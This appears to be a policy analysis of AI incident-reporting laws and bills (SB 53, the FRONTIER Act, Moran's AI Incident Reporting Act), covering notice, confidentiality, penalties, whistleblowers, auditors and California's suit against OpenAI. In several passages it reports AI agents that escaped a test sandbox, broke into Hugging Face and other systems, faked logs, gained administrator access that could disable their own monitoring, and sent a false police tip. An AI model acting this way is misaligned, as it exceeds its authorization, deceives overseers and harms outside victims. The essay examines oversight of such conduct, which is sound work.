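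Other areas of law give affected parties a right to know. Carmakers must write to the owners of recalled vehicles, and every American state requires companies to tell people if a thief has obtained certain personal data about them. These rules have a practical purpose: people who are told can stop driving the car or change a password. Likewise, a police force that knows a tip is false can avoid questioning an innocent person about a murder, and a company that knows a model has been in its network can check what was taken before its logs expire.

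A notice requirement would have helped less in Philadelphia than the police's complaint suggests. Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew what its model had done. Anthropic told the police at most about two weeks after detecting the tip, so a 72-hour deadline running from detection would have saved no more than that. Only better monitoring could have shortened the rest of the delay, for instance software that flagged any form a model submitted to a live website during a test.

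There are reasonable objections to a broad duty to notify. AI agents visit enormous numbers of websites, and a shop does not need a notice every time an agent abandons a purchase. Early notices could also be wrong or interfere with a police investigation. A narrower rule would require notice only if a model had entered someone else's system without permission, altered data there, or sent it false information outside an authorized test. The police could ask for a delay, and a developer that had not yet identified every victim could notify the ones it had found.

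That rule would have covered the false tip, the attack on Hugging Face and the 20 incomplete visa applications that another Anthropic model filed with the State Department. None of the applications was processed, and Anthropic itself reported that episode to the government. The State Department had staff who could examine the forms once they knew about them, but a small business might never find out about an incident without a notice.

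### What the public can learn

The main rules on who can see and use the reports differ widely.

| Rule | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt from public-records laws | Yes | No exemption written for incident reports | Yes, at federal, state and local level |
| Access within the agency | Need to know, for internal-use reports | Need to know, for all reports | Procedures left to the Secretary |
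| Use in court against the developer | Not restricted | Not restricted | Prohibited, with exceptions |
| Published or anonymized summary | Yearly, from January 1, 2027 | Yearly, by January 1, 2028 | None |
| Who else may see reports | Legislature, governor, state agencies, federal government | State attorneys general who opt in | Other federal agencies |

The FRONTIER Act's exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, the federal public-records law, does not cover developers' reports. It covers only the material from outside assessors that a different section requires. This seems to be a drafting error, because the sponsors plainly wanted confidentiality. Under the bill, developers would submit reports "confidentially" and few officials could read them. A developer could try to rely on the existing exemption for confidential business information, but would have to argue for it each time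 someone requested a report. The bill also does not exempt copies held by state attorneys general from state public-records laws.

Some secrecy is necessary, since a report may describe a weakness that other models share. But Wei and Heim list uses of incident data that require people outside government to see it, such as improving other products and estimating risks for insurance. For example, an insurer cannot charge developers less for using a safeguard that works if Cal OES keeps the evidence confidential.

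California's yearly summaries are meant to give the public some of this information. Cal OES must send the legislature and governor anonymized, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The first summary is due in 2027.

The summary may contain very little, since Cal OES decided that even the Hugging Face breach did not qualify, according to Mission Local. Readers would not be able to tell what an empty summary meant.

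Anonymity is also difficult with so few developers. A line about models that escaped a hacking test and attacked an AI company would identify OpenAI to anyone who had read the news. If Cal OES removed enough detail to prevent that, the line might read "one loss-of-control incident", which would teach readers nothing. A better summary would describe the cause but not the victim. It could report that a test environment had an unmonitored route to the internet and that the developer took nine days to notice. It should also give the number of reports Cal OES received and the number it rejected.

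### The bar on using a report against its author

Moran's bill restricts the use of reports more than any other AI proposal discussed here. Nobody could use a developer's report against that developer in a civil, criminal or administrative proceeding, or obtain the report through discovery, the process by which parties to a lawsuit demand each other's documents. The same protection would cover material that the developer created solely to prepare the report. Federal, state and local governments could not use the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it. Filing a report would not waive legal privilege or trade-secret protection, and the restrictions would apply to any agency that received the report.

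There are three exceptions:

- Agencies may use the information to respond to, reduce or prevent a risk to national security or public safety.
- The Secretary may use it to enforce the reporting duty itself, for example if a report was late.
- A developer remains liable for the underlying incident if someone can establish that liability from information obtained independently of the report.

Suppose a developer reports that its models broke into a hospital's network, and admits that two engineers had warned managers about the faulty sandbox a month earlier. If the hospital sues, it cannot use the report, but it can demand the engineers' emails, because the engineers did not write them to prepare a report. A memo that staff wrote after the incident is harder to classify. If they wrote it both to fix the sandbox and to inform Commerce, the hospital could probably obtain it, because the report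 was not its sole purpose.

The bar is stricter for governments. A state attorney general who first learned of the warning from the report might have to show that the evidence came from another source. American prosecutors face a similar burden, which can be hard to meet, after they compel a witness to testify in exchange for immunity. If the developer had also reported the incident to California under SB 53, which has no such bar, the attorney general could use that report instead. The federal bar would then protect the developer much less, unless Congress preempted the state duty or extended the bar to state reports.

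The exception for public safety could also allow much of what the rule prohibits. An order to withdraw a model is a form of regulation, but it is also a way to prevent a risk. Because the exceptions override the rule, Commerce could probably use a report to justify an order like the one against Fable 5. That may be right, since it would be absurd for an agency to learn of an imminent attack and be unable to act. But the bill probably would not protect developers from such an order, which may be the government action they fear most.

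### Does protection bring more reports?

The argument for use restrictions rests on the plausible claim that developers hold back because they fear legal consequences. Hoefer points out that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company found out, and what its engineers knew at the time. These facts help prevent the next incident and would help a plaintiff just as much. But developers also fear bad press, competitors and worried investors, and barring the use of reports in court doesn't address those fears. Confidentiality helps more, and a legislature can provide it without restricting courts.

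A use restriction also has to reduce a company's legal fears enough to change what it writes. Moran's bill might lead lawyers to edit reports less heavily. It would do less to encourage companies to report serious incidents, since victims could still sue on other evidence. Fear of a scandal might also deter a company, because the Secretary would have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of the incident, within 48 hours if the risk was imminent or continuing and within 30 days otherwise.

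The evidence that people report more when protected comes mostly from individuals. Pilots file many reports with the voluntary aviation system, where filing can spare them a penalty, and most physicians in the survey that Wei and Heim cite expected to report more if courts could not see the reports. Companies, however, have lawyers and a legal duty to report anyway. For incidents that clearly qualify, protection should make their reports franker but not more numerous. It could increase reports of borderline incidents, which companies now have a strong incentive to treat as outside the law.

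Finally, franker reports have to lead to fewer incidents, and the bill's ban on using reports to regulate a developer may make that harder. If Commerce learned from five reports that developers were using the same unsafe kind of sandbox, it might want to write a rule against it. The ban could give the five companies grounds to challenge that rule, although Commerce would answer that it was preventing a risk. Congress should state explicitly that agencies may use patterns across reports to write general rules.

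A use restriction covers the report but leaves the original emails, logs and witnesses available to plaintiffs. If no report had been written, they would not have had one to use either. The objection that the restriction shields wrongdoing is therefore overstated in its simple form. It is stronger where people outside the company would learn of the harm only through the report. For example, a patient whose monitor failed because of a model may never know to ask for the emails.

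A duty to notify affected parties would deal with much of this. The developer would tell the patient or the hospital the basic facts directly, giving them an independent basis for a claim, while the detailed analysis of causes stayed protected. Moran's bill includes the protection for developers but not the notice to victims.

Unlike the voluntary aviation system, the bill also doesn't distinguish honest mistakes from crimes. Moran's restriction would apply in criminal cases even if the developer had knowingly run a test that endangered people. Excluding deliberate wrongdoing would make some companies more cautious about what they wrote, but those companies are the least likely to write a candid report anyway. A restriction with that exclusion and a duty to notify victims seems worth trying. Under the present version, the public would give up a good deal for a benefit that nobody has demonstrated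 in this industry.

### Deciding what to read first

In a Carnegie study, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list triage, or how officials sort information about incidents by urgency, among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. They expect serious incidents to become more frequent and call for the state to learn enough about them. A wider duty to report for that purpose will make triage harder, because it will bring in more minor events along with the serious ones.

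SB 53 is only a start, since it requires Cal OES to review developers' reports but not the public's. Read literally, it requires review of a developer's account of a harmless episode but not of 40 complaints from people whose medical apps have all started giving the same dangerous advice. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) prefers to leave minor events to voluntary sharing. This would reduce the number of reports, but developers would decide which events were minor before any official saw the reports.

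A more useful order would rank reports first by whether the harm is continuing, then by whether the same flaw could affect other companies or victims. A report of stolen model weights would come before a report of a model's escape that ended inside the developer's own network, even if the developer described the escape in more alarming terms. Repeated complaints about one product would move up together. Reports of finished, isolated events could wait for someone with time to study their causes.

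Any sorting rule will make mistakes, so officials should also read a random sample of the reports they have set aside. Suppose an agency sets aside 1,000 reports a year as minor, and ten of them are serious. If staff read 100 at random, they have about a 65% chance of finding at least one of the ten. Reading 200 raises that to about 89%. Finding one would show that the rule needs changing, and staff could then search the remaining reports for others like it.

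## How reporting duties are enforced

Unlike a report that an official wrongly sets aside, a report that a developer never files cannot be reviewed later. A penalty deters a developer only if the developer thinks somebody will find out, and the evidence of a serious failure may exist only on the developer's servers. If a developer sees a 10% chance of discovery, a $1 million penalty has an expected cost of $100,000, which may be much less than the cost of the publicity from reporting the failure.

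### Penalties and who can seek them

The table gives the maximum civil penalties for failing to report an incident under two state laws, the two House bills and the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

| Law or bill | Maximum penalty | Who can seek or impose it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation; large developers only | California attorney general |
| RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones; large developers only | New York attorney general |
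| FRONTIER Act | $1 million per violation for each day it continues | U.S. attorney general; state attorneys general who opt in |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | $2 million per violation for each day it continues | Secretary of Commerce |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let state attorneys general sue. If the U.S. attorney general sued over the same violation, the state's case would stop until the federal one ended. The state's case would resume only if a court dismissed the federal case without a binding decision on the merits, so a lenient federal settlement might end the state's case too.

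That bill's harshest penalties are for defying an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model. They reach $10 million a day, and a person who willfully violates an order could go to prison for up to ten years. Hiding an incident that would have led to such an order carries only the ordinary civil penalty.

Under Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, also a U.S. House bill, the Secretary of Commerce could impose a penalty without going to court, but would first have to give the developer notice and a chance for a hearing. The Secretary would have to consider how serious the violation was, how long it lasted, and whether the developer had tried in good faith to comply. State attorneys general would have no role.

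### A report filed 30 days late

Suppose a large developer files an incident report 30 days late. The table compares the largest possible penalty with the yearly revenue of two invented companies, one barely large enough to count as a large developer under SB 53 and one with revenue of $20 billion. It assumes that one late report counts as one violation and that both House bills are law.

| Law or bill | Maximum penalty | Share of $500 million | Share of $20 billion |
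|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| FRONTIER Act | $30 million | 6% | 0.15% |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | $60 million | 12% | 0.3% |
| EU AI Act | €15 million or 3% of turnover | At least 3% | 3%, or $600 million |

The bigger company earns $1 million in about 26 minutes, so SB 53's penalty would hardly matter to it, although it might still care about a court finding that it broke the law. The daily penalties are more serious, but even Moran's bill would cost it only about 26 hours of revenue. Of these limits, only the EU's, which is a percentage, rises as a company grows.

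A daily penalty partly makes up for a low chance of discovery, because it grows while the developer stays silent. But it also gives a developer that has missed the deadline a reason not to come forward. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that hid an incident for 300 days could owe up to $300 million. Filing the report would reveal the whole violation, while another day of silence would add at most $1 million to a penalty the developer might never have to pay.

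The vehicle rules ease a similar problem by letting some people avoid criminal penalties if they correct a false or missing report within 30 days. An AI law could set a much lower maximum penalty for developers that file late but before anyone asks. It would need to exclude companies that file only because a journalist is about to publish the story. Moran's bill lets the Secretary reward good faith, but a company worried about penalties would probably prefer a fixed reduction to an official's discretion.

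### Employees who report their employers

An employee can reveal an incident that left no trace outside the company. As LawAI explains, California law protects any employee from retaliation for telling the authorities about a suspected violation, including a developer's failure to report a critical safety incident. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the violation happened, but doesn't have to be right.

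SB 53 adds protection for employees who report dangers that break no law, but it covers only "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, and a danger to 40 people would usually be too small to qualify.

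LawAI finds it unclear who counts as a covered employee. The term could include everyone who works on information security, or only the few members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. Contractors and outside evaluation companies have no protection, although developers often hire contractors to attack models in tests and evaluate their safety. New York's general whistleblower law is broader, since it protects contractors and covers dangers to public health that break no law.

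Critics sought stronger safeguards before SB 53 passed. According to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), late amendments weakened the bill's whistleblower protections and narrowed who was eligible. The best argument for the narrower eligibility, that people who work on these risks will make better-informed reports, seems a weak reason to exclude everyone else. The attorney general can ignore poor tips, and people without protection may not dare to send good ones.

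The limits would have mattered in the months before the Hugging Face breach. Suppose an OpenAI engineer had wanted to tell the state about the irregular activity the company noticed in May. If the activity was not a critical safety incident under SB 53, the company broke no reporting rule by not disclosing it. The engineer might have had no protection unless he or she was a covered employee or had reason to think the activity broke another law. A narrow definition of an incident therefore reduces both what companies must report and what employees can safely reveal.

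Large developers must also give covered employees a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must send monthly updates to the employee who raised the concern and quarterly updates to its board. This could fix a problem without involving the state, but LawAI warns that companies can probably work out who made a report, and the law does not explicitly forbid them from trying. The channels to the attorney general and Cal OES do not guarantee anonymity, and SB 53 does not explicitly protect an employee who goes to the press.

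The state fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, one hundredth of the maximum for failing to report an incident. An employee's lawsuit is a greater threat, since a court can award damages and order the company to stop retaliating. SB 53 also shifts the burden of proof to the employer.

Neither House bill has a whistleblower section. An employee in California who revealed a violation of the new federal duty could still rely on state law, but an employee elsewhere might have much less protection. Congress could fix this by copying SB 53's protections and extending them to contractors and outside evaluators.

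### Auditors and licensed verifiers

From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits. An auditor with access to a developer's internal records could compare the incidents it logged with those it reported. OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to California investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Many of those it had not made public may have been minor, and SB 53 may not have covered any of them. But an auditor with both lists could have asked about each one, so OpenAI would not have been the only judge of which mattered.

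A yearly audit is a slow way to find a missing report. If a developer hid an incident in January 2028, an auditor might not find it until 2029, and the developer could have replaced the model several times by then. Auditors also depend on the developer's records, so they could easily miss a failure that nobody noticed or wrote down.

The FRONTIER Act would require yearly audits too. The auditor would get access to the developer's records, staff and systems, and neither company could have a financial interest in the other. The auditor would check whether the developer had followed its own safety framework, but the bill does not require a list of unreported incidents. The audit would be much more useful for enforcement if the auditor also had to send Commerce a confidential list of logged incidents, showing which ones the developer had reported.

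The very largest developers would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess their safeguards, including those for models used internally. The organization would have to report at least every six months and send each report to Commerce and the developer at the same time. This is sensible because otherwise the developer might press for changes before officials saw the findings.

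The verifier would also have to report within seven days if new information invalidated an earlier favorable finding. It would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could order an extra assessment after a critical safety incident.

These bodies could detect much more than a yearly auditor, but developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, so lenient ones might attract more customers. The bill mainly addresses this by requiring Commerce to revoke a verifier's license in certain cases, such as when models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the developer had ignored the verifier's warning about the problem. However, the bill would protect licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, and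 would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, perhaps few companies would take on the work, but protection this broad would remove a good reason for verifiers to be careful.

The bill also has a gap in how verifiers could report violations. It lets a verifier refer violations "of this section" to the attorney general, but that section covers verification, and the duty to report incidents is in another. A verifier that found an unreported break-in would have no express instruction to refer it unless the risk was imminent. It would presumably describe the break-in as a deficiency in its next report, which could be six months away. A short amendment could require verifiers to refer any unreported critical safety incident within days.

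California legislators are considering a proposal to station independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). The auditors would resemble the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors, who can notice a problem before a plant reports it. They would still need access to the developer's systems, because they could not detect a runaway AI agent by walking around an office.

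### Powers to demand records

Moran's bill would let the Secretary of Commerce inspect developers' records, subpoena documents and testimony, and investigate abroad. These powers cover anything relevant to whether a developer has complied, so Commerce might be able to ask every covered developer for its incident log each quarter without suspecting a violation. This would be cheaper than a full audit, although a developer could still keep a poor log.

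The FRONTIER Act would not create a general subpoena power. Commerce would receive unredacted audit reports, but it could request supporting materials only for verifiers' assessments, and those would cover only the very largest developers. In the EU, the Commission can demand documents from a developer, evaluate its model, and fine it for refusing or supplying misleading information.

SB 53 does not give Cal OES a similar power to demand a developer's records. California's attorney general can issue subpoenas in an investigation, but this has not been a quick way to get information from OpenAI. The attorney general alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded to subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively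 with the office.

A power to demand records may be of limited use without a fast way to enforce it. A court can order a company to comply, but that may take months. After an AI incident, a judge might first need to order the company to preserve its logs and the exact version of the model, and leave arguments about confidentiality until later.

### What brought the Hugging Face breach to light

The public learned of the breach from its victim, Hugging Face. OpenAI told investigators that it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face informed it of the attack. No incident report, whistleblower, audit or subpoena led to the discovery.

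The attorney general alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had left the test environment and were misusing other people's resources. A whistleblower or an auditor might have drawn attention to those signs. A duty to report known incidents would have helped less if nobody at OpenAI had understood the signs.

Outsiders also provided much of what the public learned afterwards. METR and Redwood Research found the faked logs, and journalists linked OpenAI's agents to other intrusions. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other nonprofits joined, lists incidents involving various companies' models. They include an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, unauthorized access to an Australian government health database, and an AI agent getting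 around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts.

But relying on victims would leave many incidents undiscovered. Hugging Face is a technology company whose staff could recognize an autonomous agent, but a small library might notice only odd traffic. Some incidents have no outside victim. According to the attorney general, OpenAI's experimental agents also gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company. Nobody outside OpenAI could have noticed, yet such access might let agents switch off the monitoring meant to control them.

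### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the breach in September 2026. He served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30 (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 16 he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. The department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

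The suit relies on two areas of law that are older and broader than SB 53. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares, and courts can order whoever is responsible to stop. Neither requires an event to be a critical safety incident, so Bonta can sue over the breach even though Cal OES decided it did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

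The state accuses OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law of assuring customers and the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, while failing to follow its own policies. The Midas Project made a similar complaint, that OpenAI broke promises in its safety framework.

The state wants court orders requiring OpenAI to end the alleged practices, the return of improperly obtained money, and up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total depends on how the court counts violations. California courts have sometimes counted one for each customer a company misled. On that basis, OpenAI Group alone could owe more than SB 53's $1 million maximum if it had misled 401 customers, and up to $25 million if it had misled 10,000.

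Bonta may also have authority under a binding agreement with OpenAI, which he signed before clearing the company's restructuring in 2025. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, describes the agreement as requiring security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. The agreement could let the state ask questions about testing that it cannot ask under SB 53, but it binds only OpenAI, so the state could not use it if another developer's models escaped.

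According to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It also says it takes the problem seriously and will keep working with Bonta's office. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, provides some support for the objection: METR and similar groups have told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or on prompts to restrain them. If the practice is common, that is a better reason to sue or regulate other developers too than to leave OpenAI alone.

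The state's allegations are unproven, and the case could take years. A court may doubt that an attack on one company interfered with a right shared by the whole community, although the state can cite the other intrusions. Even if the state wins, a judgment about OpenAI's tests in 2026 would be a poor substitute for a rule setting out what every developer must report and by when.

The nonprofits filed their own suit four days before the state did. They are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. Private plaintiffs can use that law to seek a court order but cannot collect civil penalties, and they generally have to show that they lost money or property. The nonprofits could not have sued under SB 53, because only the attorney general can enforce its reporting duties.

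### Penalties so far

The Hugging Face breach has not led to a penalty for failing to report, and the state is suing for penalties under a different law. Of the three state laws, only SB 53 could have led to a reporting penalty by December 2026, because the other two were not yet in force. Both federal proposals are still bills, and the European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2, 2026.

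The absence of penalties is weak evidence about whether developers comply. There may have been nothing to report, the definitions may have excluded the incidents that occurred, or violations may have gone undetected. In the Hugging Face case, the definition was the immediate obstacle, and higher penalties would not have helped if the law did not require a report.

### Whether agencies can check the reports

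Checking a developer's report requires people who can read the logs, understand how the developer set up the test, and notice what the report leaves out. LawAI argues that both Cal OES and the attorney general need access to specialized expertise. Cal OES has begun to hire people who know the field, and The Criterion AI, a blog, quotes Bonta as saying that his office is "beefing up" its own AI expertise. These steps are promising, but the state has yet to show that it can check a developer's report without the developer's help.

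Checking incident reports need not take a huge staff. Suppose five developers each had 80 incidents a year, about as many as OpenAI has acknowledged, and one engineer needed a week to check each incident. That would be 400 weeks of work a year, or roughly nine engineers. A state as large as California can afford that many, although it would have to compete for them with companies that pay far more. A serious investigation like the one into the Hugging Face breach could occupy the whole team for months.

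California also has to know which companies to check. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI clearly had enough revenue to count as a large developer. SB 53 doesn't require companies to register, so an official might not know that a company had to file a report. New York and Illinois will require large developers to register, which should make it easier to notice when a scheduled report is missing.

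Funding may be a bigger problem at the federal level. The FRONTIER Act would charge developers fees, but only enough to cover the cost of registering them. Reviewing incident reports and overseeing verifiers would depend on money from Congress. Extending the fees to cover that work would be fair, since only large developers would pay and their models create most of the work.

Agencies need authority to act as well as expertise. LawAI notes that Cal OES lacks clear powers to make companies change their behavior, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law. A covered employee could therefore warn the attorney general about a real catastrophic danger, with full legal protection, and the office might have no obvious way to stop it. California could address this by letting the attorney general demand records and order an outside assessment after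 a credible warning, without first showing that the developer has broken the law.
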